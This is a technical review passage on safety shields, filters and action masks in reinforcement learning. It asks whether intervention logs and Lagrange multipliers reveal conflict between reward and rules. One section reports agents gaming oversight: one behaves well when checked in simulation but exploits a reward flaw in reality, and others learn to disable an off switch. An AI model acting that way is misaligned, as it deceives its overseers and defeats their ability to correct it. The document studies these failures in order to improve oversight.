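Carr, Junges and colleagues (2022), in *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding under Partial Observability*, switched the shield off while the agents were still learning. The agents moved around six grid worlds that they could only partly observe. In one, the agent had to reach an exit while evading a faster robot that was often out of view. The shield was an action mask that removed any action that could lead to a forbidden state or a dead end.

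Training lasted 5,000 episodes. Some agents trained with the shield for the first 1,000 episodes and then without it. For others, the shield was active with a probability $p$ that fell gradually from 1 to 0. An episode could contain at most one violation, and the counts below are averages over the six grid worlds.

| Shield | Violations during training | Violations after training |
|---|---|---|
| Never on | 3,153 | 1,023 |
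| Always on | 0 | 0 |
| Switched off suddenly | 1,867 | 502 |
| Switched off gradually | 27 | 5 |

After the sudden switch-off, agents broke the rule in 1,867 of the remaining 4,000 training episodes, or 47%. Carr and colleagues explain that such an agent has learned some good decisions but relied on the shield for others, so it must now learn to avoid some unsafe actions. With the gradual method, the agent occasionally experiences the consequences of a forbidden action while the shield still protects it most of the time. The total of 27 depends on how quickly $p$ fell, because a slow decline keeps the shield active for many more episodes. The 5 violations after training are better evidence that the agents had learned the rule.

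Even the sudden switch-off left agents safer than those that had never had a shield, the reverse of the Snake result. This may be partly because Carr and colleagues' agents kept learning without the shield, while the Snake policies were frozen before the test. The comparison group was also weaker, because rewards were rare in these grid worlds and unshielded agents often failed to learn the task at all. In a maze of traps, an unshielded agent that moved at random ended with a large negative reward 95% of the time. A shield that keeps such an agent alive long enough to find the exit gives it useful experience it would otherwise miss.

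### Later experiments with drones and robot teams

Later work confirms that good performance under a shield can hide an agent's dependence on it. In *Safety Filtering While Training*, Pizarro Bejarano, Brunke and Schoellig (2024) trained a simulated quadrotor to fly a figure of eight. They deliberately made the rule conflict with the task by making the permitted area 5% smaller than the figure. During training, they subtracted $\alpha\,\lVert a_{\text{proposed}}-a_{\text{executed}}\rVert^2$ from the reward at each step, so larger corrections brought larger penalties. They trained five PPO agents for each value of the weight $\alpha$ and tested them from 100 starting points. The highest possible return was 250.

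| Penalty weight $\alpha$ | Return, filter on | Return, filter off |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 212.6 | 11.2 |
| 1 | 214.1 | 31.2 |
| 10 | 210.7 | 210.7 |
| 100 | 202.4 | 202.3 |

The returns with the filter on differ by less than their standard deviations of about 14. An engineer who picked the highest return would choose $\alpha=1$, which produced policies that were almost useless without the filter. Setting $\alpha=10$ would lower the filtered return by only 3.4 points and eliminate the average loss of performance from removing the filter, although the unfiltered returns at this setting still varied a lot (standard deviation 50).

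Policies that earn equal returns may not obey the constraints equally well. All the policies broke the constraints once the filter was removed, including those trained with $\alpha=100$, although larger penalties led to fewer violations. At $\alpha=10$, the drone no longer needed the filter to fly well but still needed it to stay within the limits. Pizarro Bejarano and colleagues advise keeping the filter even when training penalizes corrections.

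*Distilling Safety Filters for Filter-free Multi-agent RL* (Gadipudi, Sojoudi and Tomlin, 2026) reports an even wider gap between performance and safety. In its simulations, teams of disc-shaped robots had to cross an arena without hitting obstacles or each other. With the filter off, three robots trained with SAC behind it reached all their goals, but at least one collision occurred in 98.3% of episodes. The researchers attribute this to action aliasing, in which the filter replaces many different unsafe proposals with the same safe action, so learning can overvalue the unsafe ones.

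A different kind of training mostly removed the policy's dependence on the filter. The filter prevents near-collisions, so the training data contain few examples of how to get out of one. Gadipudi and colleagues therefore generated artificial situations in which robots were moving towards a nearby obstacle, wall or robot. They used the filter to compute a safe action for each situation and trained the policy to imitate those actions, a technique they call distillation. No robot had to enter a dangerous situation during this training, because the filter can compute a safe action without any robot moving.

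In the three-robot setting, SAC combined with distillation had no collisions without the filter. A method that learned only from the safe actions the robots had executed, without distillation, still had collisions in 8% of episodes. On teams of 16, the three-robot policies from both methods without distillation had collisions in every episode, while those trained with distillation had them in 2% to 13%. Avoiding bad training data therefore helped with three robots, but the policy also needed examples from situations the filter had kept it out of.

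Their main method combines distillation with learning from executed actions. Robots trained this way that could sense only their surroundings had no collisions in 1,800 unfiltered episodes, 300 in each of six settings. Zero collisions in 300 episodes is compatible with a true collision rate of about 1%. Robots trained with the same method but given a full view of the arena had collisions in 7% to 8% of episodes in the hardest setting. An earlier method, which penalizes interventions and rewards robots for staying clear of the safety boundary, did about as well with a single robot with simple dynamics. With three robots, four obstacles, local sensing and more realistic dynamics, robots trained with the earlier method had collisions in 44% of episodes.

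These results revise the earlier conclusion that a policy trained with a shield will always need one. But collisions returned when the teams grew far beyond their training size, so the results don't show that a distilled policy is safe everywhere.

Other researchers avoid the problem by keeping the filter after training. *Provably Optimal Reinforcement Learning under Safety Filtering* (2025) proves that, if a filter prevents every violation and restricts the agent as little as possible, an agent trained behind it converges to the best policy that satisfies the constraints. The result applies to the policy and the filter together, so the policy alone may still propose forbidden actions. *Turning Safety into Competence* (2026) describes using the same filter in training and deployment as critical to its method. Its robots learn to avoid unnecessary overrides, so a low intervention rate could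 partly reflect skill at working with that particular filter.

### Did intervention counts predict what happened after removal?

If an intervention log is a good guide to what a policy would do alone, policies with more interventions should break the rule more often once the filter is off. Most of these experiments can't test that prediction. Könighofer and colleagues don't report how many actions the shield blocked, and Pizarro Bejarano and colleagues don't report how often their filter intervened. Carr and colleagues used a mask, so there were no forbidden proposals to count.

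In an appendix, Hamilton and colleagues report the average number of interventions per episode with the filter on and the average number of violations with it off, but they don't analyse whether one predicts the other. A selection from the docking tasks follows. "Speeding penalty" means that the agents trained without a filter and lost reward for breaking the speed limit, and "intervention penalty" means that they trained with the filter and lost reward when it acted.

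| Task, filter and algorithm | Training | Interventions, filter on | Violations, filter off |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2D, implicit simplex, PPO | Speeding penalty | 0.6 | 1.0 |
| 2D, implicit simplex, PPO | Filter, no penalty | 137 | 148 |
| 2D, implicit simplex, PPO | Intervention penalty | 108 | 148 |
| 3D, implicit simplex, PPO | Intervention penalty | 0.001 | 1.2 |
| 3D, implicit simplex, SAC | Speeding penalty | 0.1 | 18 |
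| 2D, implicit ASIF, PPO | Speeding penalty | 138 | 1.0 |
| 2D, implicit ASIF, PPO | Intervention penalty | 205 | 156 |
| 3D, implicit ASIF, PPO | Speeding penalty | 724 | 1.3 |

For PPO agents with simplex filters, the intervention count was a good predictor of violations without the filter. The appendix covers 20 such settings in the docking tasks. In seven of them, the filter intervened about once per episode or less, and the unfiltered agents averaged about one violation. In the other 13, it intervened more than 100 times per episode, and the unfiltered agents averaged between 15 and 155 violations. The lowest of these averages come from episodes that ended after 15 to 18 steps, with violations at nearly every step. No setting fell between these two groups, so it's unclear from these data how well the count would separate moderately safe policies from moderately unsafe ones.

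A high number of interventions by an ASIF filter could be a false alarm. In two dimensions, the implicit ASIF filter intervened 138 times per episode on agents that had trained with a speeding penalty, but those agents averaged one violation without the filter. Hamilton and colleagues note that a simplex filter waits until the last moment to intervene, while an ASIF filter steers the agent away from the boundary of the safe states. An agent flying just under the speed limit would therefore probably trigger many small corrections even when it was not about to break the rule.

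The size of the corrections wouldn't have revealed the false alarm. Corrections averaged 0.24 for these agents and 0.28 for the agents trained with the intervention penalty, which committed 156 violations per episode without the filter. In three dimensions, the implicit ASIF filter intervened at almost every step, regardless of what the agent had learned. Agents trained with the speeding penalty docked in 3% of episodes with this filter on and 80% with it off.

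A low count could be falsely reassuring too. In three dimensions, the implicit simplex filter intervened only 0.11 times per episode on SAC agents trained with a speeding penalty, but without the filter they averaged 18.1 violations, with a standard deviation of 22.0. If $N$ is the number of violations in an unfiltered episode, a standard inequality gives

$$P(N>0)\;\ge\;\frac{(\mathbb{E}N)^2}{\mathbb{E}[N^2]}=\frac{18.1^2}{18.1^2+22.0^2}\approx 0.40.$$

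So at least 40% of the unfiltered episodes contained a violation, while at most 11% of the filtered ones contained an intervention. Wagener and colleagues' bound then implies that violations occurred in at least 29% of episodes with the filter on. Either the filter let many violations through, or the researchers counted violations against a slightly stricter limit than the filter enforced. Either way, the filter's log would have made these agents look much more obedient than they were.

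All these numbers are averages over ten agents. Groups with many interventions often did badly without a simplex filter, but the averages don't show whether the agents with the most interventions within a group were the ones that failed. Hamilton and colleagues tested every agent with the filter on and off, so they should be able to check this in their own records.

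## How does the learning algorithm decide whether a filter's log reveals conflict?

A shield's log records the actions a policy proposed, and the policy learns what to propose from the results of its earlier proposals. When the shield replaces a proposed action, the results come from the replacement, but the learning algorithm can credit them to either action. It can also take the shield into account or ignore it. Two agents with the same reward, rule and shield can therefore produce very different logs.

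### Separating the proposed policy from the executed one

Langlois and Everitt (2021), in *How RL Agents Behave When Their Actions Are Modified*, add one function to the Markov decision process. They write $P_A(a\mid\pi,s)$ for the probability that action $a$ reaches the environment in state $s$ when the agent's policy is $\pi$. If nothing interferes, this is just $\pi(a|s)$. They call the extended model a modified-action Markov decision process. It separates the proposed policy $\pi$, which the algorithm adjusts, from the executed policy

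$$\dot\pi(a|s)=P_A(a\mid\pi,s),$$

which determines what the agent actually does.

If a shield always replaces the ward with the detour, $P_A$ gives the detour a probability of 1 whatever the robot proposes. For an action mask, $P_A$ is the rescaled policy. $P_A$ can also depend on the whole policy, not just its choice in the current state, so the model covers a supervisor who tests the policy in a simulator before letting it act. The model also covers physical damage, such as a worn motor that no longer carries out some commands.

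### Four objectives

Many algorithms learn a value $Q(s,a)$, the expected return from taking action $a$ in state $s$ and continuing from there. They use some version of the equation

$$Q(s,a)=R(s,a)+\gamma\,\mathbb{E}_{s'}\big[V(s')\big],$$

where $R(s,a)$ is the immediate reward and $V(s')$ is the value of the next state. The policy then proposes the action with the highest $Q$. Langlois and Everitt compare three ways of calculating $V(s')$:

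- Bellman optimality, the basis of the algorithm Q-learning, uses the value of the best next action, $\max_{a'}Q(s',a')$.
- The virtual policy value averages $Q(s',a')$ over the actions the policy would propose next.
- The empirical policy value averages it over the actions that will be executed next.

Their fourth objective, reward maximisation, doesn't use $Q$. An algorithm of this kind tries out whole policies and keeps those that collect the most reward. Evolution strategies, for example, do this repeatedly, varying the policies each time.

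In an ordinary Markov decision process, all four objectives lead to an optimal policy. With a shield, they can lead to different policies. The function $P_A$ doesn't appear in the equations for Bellman optimality or the virtual policy value, so their solutions are the same as if there were no shield. An agent trained on either objective proposes whatever action would be best without a shield, no matter how often the shield overrides it. Its log would be good evidence of price conflict because, ties aside, the agent proposes a forbidden action only where that action would earn more than any permitted one.

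When a reward-maximising agent proposes a forbidden action, it earns only what the shield's replacement action earns. The agent therefore avoids the proposal if another permitted action earns more, and is indifferent if the replacement is already the best permitted action. In both cases, its proposals do not depend on what the forbidden action would have earned.

The empirical policy value accounts for the shield at all later steps but ignores it at the current one, since $Q(s,a)$ assumes that $a$ is executed now. Because of this inconsistency, there can be cases where no policy satisfies the equations. In one of Langlois and Everitt's examples, the third of three actions looks best unless the policy chooses it with certainty, in which case a modification makes it worse than the first. The agent therefore has a reason to move towards the third action until it chooses it with certainty, and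 then a reason to move away, so its intervention rate might never settle.

### The agent with the cleanest log

Langlois and Everitt tested the four objectives in a small environment where the reward has a flaw the agent can exploit. The agent first chooses whether to do a task in simulation or in reality, and 10% of the time it ends up in the one it didn't choose. In simulation, completing the task earns 0 and exploiting the flaw earns 1. In reality, they earn 2 and 3. Whenever the agent reaches reality, a supervisor checks what its policy would do in simulation. If the policy would exploit the flaw there, the supervisor aborts the real task and the agent gets −3.

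The table shows the policies that resulted in all 100 training runs. The last two columns follow from the rules of the environment.

| Algorithm | Objective | First choice | In simulation | In reality | Average reward | Episodes with an intervention |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Q-learning | Bellman optimality | Reality | Exploit | Exploit | −2.6 | 90% |
| Virtual Sarsa | Virtual policy value | Reality | Exploit | Exploit | −2.6 | 90% |
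| Empirical Sarsa | Empirical policy value | Simulation | Exploit | Exploit | 0.6 | 10% |
| Evolution strategy | Reward maximisation | Reality | Complete | Exploit | 2.7 | 0% |

The evolution strategy found a policy that behaves well in simulation but in reality exploits the flaw in the reward. In 90% of episodes it does what the supervisor is meant to prevent, yet it never triggers the supervisor. Q-learning gets far less reward and triggers the supervisor constantly. Langlois and Everitt argue that Q-learning and Virtual Sarsa are still preferable, because they make that flaw obvious to whoever is watching.

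The evolution strategy's exploit depends on this supervisor's indirect method, because an ordinary shield that checked the real action would have blocked it. An agent can also keep interventions out of its log by avoiding the shield. In a second environment, a supervisor may stop the agent on its way to a goal unless the agent first disables its off switch. Empirical Sarsa and the evolution strategy learned to disable the switch, while Q-learning and Virtual Sarsa did not.

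Ignoring modifications also has a drawback. In a third environment, the agent can drink whisky for a small reward, after which most of its actions become random. Q-learning and Virtual Sarsa drank it because they ignored the later interference with their actions. The other two algorithms avoided it. Langlois and Everitt note that Q-learning would also avoid the whisky if the training data recorded the action the agent proposed instead of the action that was executed, because it would then treat the randomness as part of the environment. So whether Q-learning ignores a shield or adapts to it can depend on which of these actions the training data records.

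These four categories don't cover every algorithm. REINFORCE, a simple policy-gradient method (one that directly adjusts the probabilities of actions), behaved differently from the others in a task where a modification favoured the actions the policy was least likely to choose. It chose the best and second-best of three actions about equally often, while Q-learning always chose the best. Langlois and Everitt leave an exact account of REINFORCE's behaviour to future work. PPO, which many of the shield experiments used, is also a policy-gradient method, so we can't assume that it belongs in one of the four categories.

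### The experience a strict shield withholds

Langlois and Everitt prove that Q-learning and Virtual Sarsa converge to the values of the unshielded environment if, among other conditions, the agent executes every action in every state infinitely often during training. An agent usually meets this condition by occasionally trying a random action, but they point out that this isn't guaranteed to work when something modifies its actions. If the robot proposes to enter the ward and the shield sends it on the detour, the robot learns nothing about the ward.

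Their own supervisor was lenient enough to avoid this problem. The agents acted at random 10% of the time, even when the supervisor tested them in simulation, so an agent that preferred to exploit the flaw still did something else in about 7% of tests. After those tests, the supervisor let it act freely in reality, where it could learn that exploiting the flaw earned a reward of 3.

A perfect shield gives no such opportunity. Suppose the delivery robot uses Q-learning on executed actions, and each trip is a separate episode. Its estimate for the detour approaches 7, but its estimate for the ward never changes because it never enters the ward. If the estimate started at 0, the robot soon settles on the detour and its log shows almost no interventions. If it started at 20, the robot proposes the ward on every trip forever. In both cases the log reflects a number the programmer picked before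 training. (With a neural network, the estimate for the ward can also shift as a side effect of training on other situations, but this says little about what the ward would pay.)

If the shield occasionally lets the robot into the ward, the robot's estimate for the ward approaches 10 and it proposes the ward on every trip. The log then correctly shows that the rule reduces the robot's reward. This is a problem for the designer, because the shield has to fail sometimes for the log to be informative. Experience from a simulator, or from trips the robot made before the rule existed, might supply this information without any new breaches.

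### Action aliasing

When actions are continuous, many shields execute the permitted action closest to the proposal. Markgraf, Sawant and colleagues (2025), in *Safe Reinforcement Learning using Action Projection*, write this projection as

$$\Phi(x,u)=\arg\min_{\tilde u}\ \tfrac12\lVert\tilde u-u\rVert^2\quad\text{subject to } s(x,\tilde u)\le 0,$$

where $x$ is the state, $u$ is the proposed action and the inequality describes the permitted actions. They assume that the permitted set is convex, meaning that it contains every point on a straight line between any two of its members, so there is always exactly one closest action.

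For example, suppose an action consists of a forward speed and a turning speed, and the rule limits the forward speed to 1. If the agent proposes $(1.5,\,0.2)$, $(4,\,0.2)$ or $(100,\,0.2)$, the shield executes $(1,\,0.2)$. All three proposals lead to the same next state and reward. Gadipudi and colleagues attributed their robots' collisions to this action aliasing. Markgraf and colleagues prove that it affects all forbidden actions that lie directly outward from the same point on the boundary of the permitted set.

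Aliasing affects learning through the critic, a network that estimates how good each action is. Algorithms with deterministic policies, which choose a single action in each state, improve the policy by shifting its action in whichever direction raises the critic's estimate. But an accurate critic gives the same value to forward speeds of 1.5, 4 and 100, so its estimate is flat across those speeds. The critic therefore doesn't move the policy back towards the permitted range, even if the best forward speed is 0.5. Markgraf and colleagues call this a flat-lining critic. In their illustration with a simulated quadrotor, the best action was permitted and a policy without a filter found it. With the filter, the policy's proposed actions never entered the permitted set, and the actions the filter substituted were not the best ones either.

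Aliasing also makes the size of a correction hard to interpret. If a proposal that needs a correction of 99 earns the same reward as one that needs a correction of 0.5, training doesn't favor either. The difference in size may come from the network's starting weights or from errors in the critic. Such errors can sometimes help, since an inaccurate critic may have a slope where an accurate one would be flat, and that slope may happen to point back towards the permitted actions.

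### The same filter in the environment and in the policy

A designer can treat the projection as part of the environment, so that the agent proposes $u$ and only sees what happens next. Alternatively, the designer can make it the last layer of the policy and train through it. The best achievable return is the same in both cases, as Markgraf and colleagues prove, but the second option handles aliasing differently. The chain rule gives

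$$\nabla_\theta\,\Phi(x,\pi_\theta(x))=\nabla_u\Phi(x,u)\,\nabla_\theta\pi_\theta(x),$$

where $\theta$ stands for the policy's parameters. In the speed example, changing a forward speed above 1 has no effect on the executed action, while changing the turning speed has its full effect. The derivative of the projection is therefore

$$\nabla_u\Phi=\begin{pmatrix}0&0\\0&1\end{pmatrix},$$

which deletes any signal about the forward speed. If the proposal lies beyond a corner of the permitted set, the signal about both speeds can vanish. An inaccurate critic can't help here, because the zero comes from the filter.

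For some algorithms with random policies, the filter's placement makes no difference. Advantage Actor-Critic (A2C) learns the value of states rather than actions, and with either placement it adjusts the probability of the action the policy originally proposed. Markgraf and colleagues prove that its updates are identical in both cases.

They tested A2C and TD3, which learns deterministic policies, on four simulated tasks: balancing a pendulum, stabilising a quadrotor, steering a small robot around obstacles to a goal, and managing a building's battery and heat pump. They trained seven agents per setting. Some of them also trained with the squared-correction penalty that Pizarro Bejarano and colleagues used, weighted by $w$. The table gives TD3's average interventions, followed by its average returns. Returns closer to zero are better.

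| Task | Filter in the environment | Filter in the policy | Filter in the environment, penalty $w=1$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pendulum | 0.01; −11.5 | 4.1; −10.5 | 0.07; −23.3 |
| Quadrotor | 194.2; −49.4 | 199.7; −66.3 | 65.6; −43.3 |
| Robot with obstacles | 83.9; −34.2 | 81.7; −51.3 | 94.0; −39.1 |
| Building energy | 17.2; −16.1 | 23.0; −26.5 | 0.0; −23.1 |

Without penalties, TD3 did much worse on three of the four tasks when the filter was in the policy. Several of those training runs failed to converge, as one would expect if the filter removed part of the learning signal. The intervention counts don't reliably reflect the drop in performance. For the robot with obstacles, the return was much worse with the filter in the policy, but the number of interventions was slightly lower.

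The choice of algorithm could matter even more. On the pendulum task, with the same rule, the same filter in the environment and no penalty, TD3 agents averaged 0.01 interventions and A2C agents averaged 170. The rule conflicted little with the reward, since the permitted region surrounds the upright position that the agent is supposed to reach. The A2C agents earned an average return of −177, so the filter probably intervened because they had failed to learn the task, not because they had learned to pursue something forbidden.

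With a penalty, TD3's interventions on the building task fell from 17.2 to zero, and its return fell from −16.1 to −23.1. The penalty seems to have lowered the return by making learning harder or the agents too cautious. Obeying the rule did not require this loss, because the filter had already made every executed action comply. A policy that proposed exactly what the filter had been executing would have had no interventions and kept the return of −16.1. Returns also varied a lot between episodes, with standard deviations of 9 and 12.

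A2C agents avoided this loss. With $w=1$, their interventions on the building task fell from 17.5 to 4.7 and their return rose slightly, from −14.1 to −13.7. These figures need some caution because one column of the published A2C results for this task is identical to the TD3 results and may be a copying error.

For A2C on the quadrotor, raising $w$ from 0.1 to 1 reduced interventions from 162 to 64, but the return stayed at about −50. On the obstacle task, the penalty with $w=1$ raised A2C's interventions from 57 to 100 and lowered its return from −19 to −50. Markgraf and colleagues say this task is difficult because an obstacle always lies between the robot and its goal, so performance must be weighed against safety. They don't explain why the penalty increased interventions. Perhaps the penalised robots got stuck against obstacles and kept triggering the filter.

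When the filter is part of the policy, a penalty in the reward can't restore the lost signal. One remedy adds the size of the current correction directly to the training loss. This moves forbidden proposals only as far as the boundary, so it could leave many tiny corrections in the log. Markgraf and colleagues propose a second critic that predicts all future corrections and can move proposals further inside the boundary. On every task, at least one of the two remedies matched or beat the penalised agents trained with the filter in the environment, but training through the filter took roughly 3 to 12 times as long.

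### Masked actions receive no gradient

An action mask removes the learning signal more directly. Huang and Ontañón (2020), in *A Closer Look at Invalid Action Masking in Policy Gradient Algorithms*, give an example with four actions that have equal scores, so each has a probability of 25%. The agent takes the first action and receives a reward of 1. Ordinary policy-gradient learning changes the four scores in proportion to

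$$(0.75,\,-0.25,\,-0.25,\,-0.25).$$

If a mask removes the third action, the other three have a probability of one third each, and the update becomes

$$(0.67,\,-0.33,\,0,\,-0.33).$$

The masked action's score doesn't change, because the mask replaced it with a large negative constant before the calculation. Huang and Ontañón prove that the resulting gradient is correct for the masked policy. The gradient contains no information about the masked action because the masked policy never takes that action.

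The probability that the unmasked policy would give to the masked third action can still change. After one update of this size, the scores of the permitted actions are further apart, and that probability drops from 25% to about 23%. If each score can change independently, the updates to the permitted scores always add up to zero. From equal starting scores, this means that the masked action's probability falls as the policy develops a clear favourite among the permitted actions. It would fall by the same amount however valuable the masked action was. A declining probability may therefore look like growing obedience when the agent has only developed a stronger preference among the permitted actions.

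Huang and Ontañón also removed the mask after training. Their agents played a simple strategy game in which a worker had to collect resources. On each move, the agent selected a unit on the map, and the mask blocked locations without a usable unit. An invalid selection only wasted the move. A game lasted at most 200 moves, and the results are averages over four random seeds.

| Map size | Return with mask | Return without mask | Invalid unit selections per game without mask |
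|---|---|---|---|
| 4 × 4 | 40 | 33.5 | 64 |
| 10 × 10 | 40 | 25.9 | 129 |
| 16 × 16 | 40 | 17.3 | 165 |
| 24 × 24 | 40 | 17.4 | 150 |

On the largest map, about three quarters of the moves selected an invalid unit. Random selection would have been invalid more than 99% of the time, so the agents had learned something about which units to use, presumably because training had raised the scores of the useful ones. *Policy-Based Reinforcement Learning with Action Masking for Dynamic Job Shop Scheduling* states that agents trained with such a mask don't learn it and still depend on it after training. The results on the small map suggest that this claim is too strong, but it becomes more accurate as the number of forbidden options grows.

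The agents made the invalid selections because they hadn't learned to avoid them. The selections earned no reward, so they also weren't evidence of conflict in any interesting sense.

### Avoidance that spreads to permitted actions

Training without a mask can cause the opposite problem. Huang and Ontañón trained other agents without one and subtracted reward for invalid actions. On the three larger maps, these agents seldom chose invalid actions in most settings, but they collected almost nothing, with average returns of at most 1 out of 40. For many of them, an intervention log would have recorded almost no conflict with the rules.

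Zabounidis, Siegelmann and colleagues (2026), in *Overcoming Valid Action Suppression in Unmasked Policy Gradient Algorithms*, offer an explanation for such failures. In their main example, an agent walks along a corridor towards a staircase. The action "descend" is invalid everywhere in the corridor, so training keeps lowering its probability there. The network uses the same parameters for the corridor and the staircase, so the probability also falls at the staircase. When the agent arrives, it may hardly ever try to descend, even though that is the only way forward.

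They prove a bound for policies whose scores are linear in a set of shared features. If an action is invalid in every state the agent has visited but valid in a new state $s^*$, then after $T$ updates

$$\pi_T(a\mid s^*)\le\frac{e^{-K_T}}{n},$$

where $n$ is the number of actions and $K_T$ adds up how strongly each update has pushed the action down at $s^*$. For example, with 10 actions and a push of 0.01 per update, the probability falls from 10% to at most 0.07% after 500 updates. The bound requires that invalid actions are always worse than the best valid one, and that the features of $s^*$ overlap with those of the visited states. An entropy bonus, which rewards the agent for keeping its choices varied, stops the probability from falling all the way to zero but makes learning less efficient.

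A shield that penalises forbidden proposals could create the same conditions. Suppose the hospital bans the robot from the ward only during visiting hours. A penalised robot might learn the timetable, or it might learn to avoid the ward at all hours. Its intervention count would be zero in either case, so engineers would have to check how often it proposes entering the ward outside visiting hours.

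Masking prevents this suppression, but it doesn't train the network to distinguish states where an action is valid from states where it isn't. Zabounidis and colleagues measured the correlation between the network's internal features in these two kinds of states. It was about 0.8 with masking alone and about 0.4 when they also trained the network to predict which actions were valid. Agents scored 43.2 when they used these predictions as the mask and 43.9 when they used the true mask. Logging such predictions alongside the masked probabilities could be useful, because they show whether the network recognises forbidden actions, which the masked probabilities don't.

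### What the training data record

The delivery robot example shows that what the log reveals depends heavily on what training stores. Entering the ward gives a reward of 10, taking the detour gives 7, and a shield replaces every proposal to enter the ward with the detour. Let $p$ be the probability that the robot proposes the ward, starting at 50%.

First, suppose training stores the proposal together with the reward that followed. As in the earlier example where both routes had a reward of 7, both proposals earn the same reward, so training has no systematic effect on $p$. The robot keeps proposing the ward on half of its trips, and would do so even if the ward's reward were 5 or 1,000. In practice, a simple policy-gradient algorithm makes noisy updates, so $p$ may drift towards 0% or 100% by chance. Subtracting the average reward from each reward before the update, a common way to reduce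 noise, would stop the drift here because the difference is always zero.

With a penalty of 1 for each shield intervention, a ward proposal earns 6 and a detour proposal earns 7, so the expected reward is $7-p$ and learning pushes $p$ towards zero. If $p$ depends on a single score through the usual logistic function and training follows the exact gradient with a step size of 0.1, $p$ falls to 1% after about 1,100 updates. With a penalty of 0.01, this would take about 100 times as long. Obeying the rule loses 3 units of reward per trip, but this loss doesn't affect the calculation because the shield has already made the ward's reward unattainable. Even a tiny penalty therefore eventually removes the interventions.

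A third option is to store the executed action as if the policy had chosen it. Hamilton and colleagues did this with the pendulum agents that became dependent on their filter. The robot's training data then contain only detours. A simple policy-gradient algorithm makes an action more likely when its reward is positive, so a reward of 7 raises the probability of the detour and the interventions disappear. If the designer subtracts 10 from both rewards, the reward becomes 0 for the ward and −3 for the detour. The difference is still 3, but every detour now lowers the probability of proposing another one, and the robot ends up proposing the ward on every trip. Subtracting the average reward would remove this effect as well, and $p$ would then hardly change.

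If a mask replaces the shield, the detour is the only action left, so its probability is always 1. The gradient is therefore zero, and the probability the policy gives the masked action before masking stays at 50%.

The table compares these cases with the two Q-learning robots described earlier, leaving aside random exploration.

| What training uses | Ward proposals in the long run | If the ward paid 5 instead of 10 |
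|---|---|---|
| Proposal, with the reward that followed | 50% on average | No change |
| Proposal, with a penalty of 1 | 0% | No change |
| Executed action, policy gradient without subtracting the average reward | 0% if the detour's reward is positive, 100% if it is negative | No change |
| Executed action, Q-learning, perfect shield | 0% or 100%, depending on the initial estimate | No change |
| Executed action, Q-learning, shield sometimes lets the robot in | 100% | 0% |
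| Action mask | 50% (masked probability) | No change |

Only the Q-learning robot with a leaky shield produces a log that depends on the ward's reward. Even this log shows only which route has the higher reward, because the robot would propose the ward on every trip whether obeying the rule reduced its reward by 3 units or 300.

The penalised robot would probably pass a removal test. If engineers froze its policy and switched off the shield, it would keep taking the detour because it has learned not to propose going through the ward. If they let it keep learning without the shield or the penalty, any trip through the ward would earn a reward of 10 and make the next one more likely.

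## What does the size of a Lagrange multiplier say about conflict?

Even the most informative log in the robot example showed only that the ward gave more reward than the detour, not how much more. A Lagrange multiplier is supposed to measure the difference. The optimal multiplier does so under certain conditions, and it depends only on the rewards, the environment and the rule. The multiplier in a training log also depends on the policy's past behaviour and the training algorithm's settings, so it can be far from the optimal one.

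### From a limit to a price

The Lagrangian puts the expected return $J(\pi)$ and the limit $d$ on the expected cost $J_c(\pi)$ into one expression:

$$L(\pi,\lambda)=J(\pi)-\lambda\,\big(J_c(\pi)-d\big),\qquad \lambda\ge 0.$$

For a policy that respects the limit, the bracket is zero or negative, so $L$ is at least as large as the policy's return. Let $D(\lambda)$ be the highest value of $L$ that any policy can reach, and let $P^*$ be the best return available under the rule. Then $D(\lambda)\ge P^*$ for every $\lambda$. The optimal multiplier $\lambda^*$ minimizes this upper bound, and the difference $D(\lambda^*)-P^*$ is the duality gap.

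Paternain and colleagues proved that the gap is zero if rewards are bounded and at least one policy satisfies every constraint with some margin (Slater's condition). The key step in the proof is that policies can be mixed. Suppose one policy has a return of 10 and a cost of 1, and another has a return of 7 and a cost of 0. An agent that tosses a coin before each episode to choose between them averages a return of 8.5 and a cost of 0.5, and a single randomised policy can achieve the same averages. The curve of best return against the cost limit therefore never dips below a straight line between two of its points, which makes the gap zero.

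The theorem assumes that the agent can use any policy, including random ones. A neural network can only approximate most of them. Paternain and colleagues show that if the network's action probabilities in every state are off by at most $\epsilon$ in total, the long-run frequencies of states and actions are off by at most $\epsilon/(1-\gamma)$, or $100\epsilon$ for a discount factor of 0.99. The gap for a neural network is therefore small rather than zero.

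Two useful facts follow when the gap is zero. First, the best permitted policy $\pi^*$ satisfies

$$P^*=D(\lambda^*)\;\ge\; L(\pi^*,\lambda^*)=P^*-\lambda^*\big(J_c(\pi^*)-d\big)\;\ge\; P^*.$$

Both ends are equal, so $\lambda^*(J_c(\pi^*)-d)=0$. This condition, called complementary slackness, means that either the optimal multiplier is zero or the best policy reaches the limit $d$ exactly.

Second, write $P(d)$ for the best return under a limit of $d$. For any policy with a cost of at most some other limit $d'$, the definition of $L$ gives $J(\pi)=L(\pi,\lambda^*)+\lambda^*(J_c(\pi)-d)$, and therefore

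$$P(d')\le P(d)+\lambda^*(d'-d).$$

Relaxing the limit by one unit can raise the return by at most the optimal multiplier, $\lambda^*$. If the curve $P(d)$ is smooth at $d$, $\lambda^*$ is exactly its slope, the rate at which the return rises as the limit is relaxed. A positive $\lambda^*$ is therefore evidence of price conflict.

### A robot that may use the ward on 10% of trips

Suppose the hospital lets the delivery robot enter the ward on at most 10% of trips. The ward still earns 10 and the detour 7. Each trip is a separate episode, every entry has a cost of 1, and $p$ is the share of trips that go through the ward. The Lagrangian is

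$$L=7+3p-\lambda(p-0.1)=7+0.1\lambda+(3-\lambda)\,p.$$

The best choice is $p=1$ when $\lambda$ is below 3, which gives $D(\lambda)=10-0.9\lambda$, and $p=0$ when $\lambda$ is above 3, which gives $D(\lambda)=7+0.1\lambda$. The two lines meet at $\lambda^*=3$, where $D=7.3$. A robot that enters the ward on exactly 10% of trips also earns 7.3, so the duality gap is zero.

A robot that could not randomise would have to either always enter or never enter. Only never entering respects the limit, and it earns 7, so the gap for this robot would be 0.3.

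The same calculation gives the optimal multiplier for variations on the example.

| Change to the example | Optimal multiplier | Trips through the ward | Average reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 3 | 10% | 7.3 |
| The detour earns 4 | 6 | 10% | 4.6 |
| The detour earns 12 | 0 | 0% | 12 |
| All rewards are ten times as large | 30 | 10% | 73 |
| Each entry has a cost of 100, with a limit of 10 | 0.03 | 10% | 7.3 |
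| The limit is zero | Any value from 3 up | 0% | 7 |

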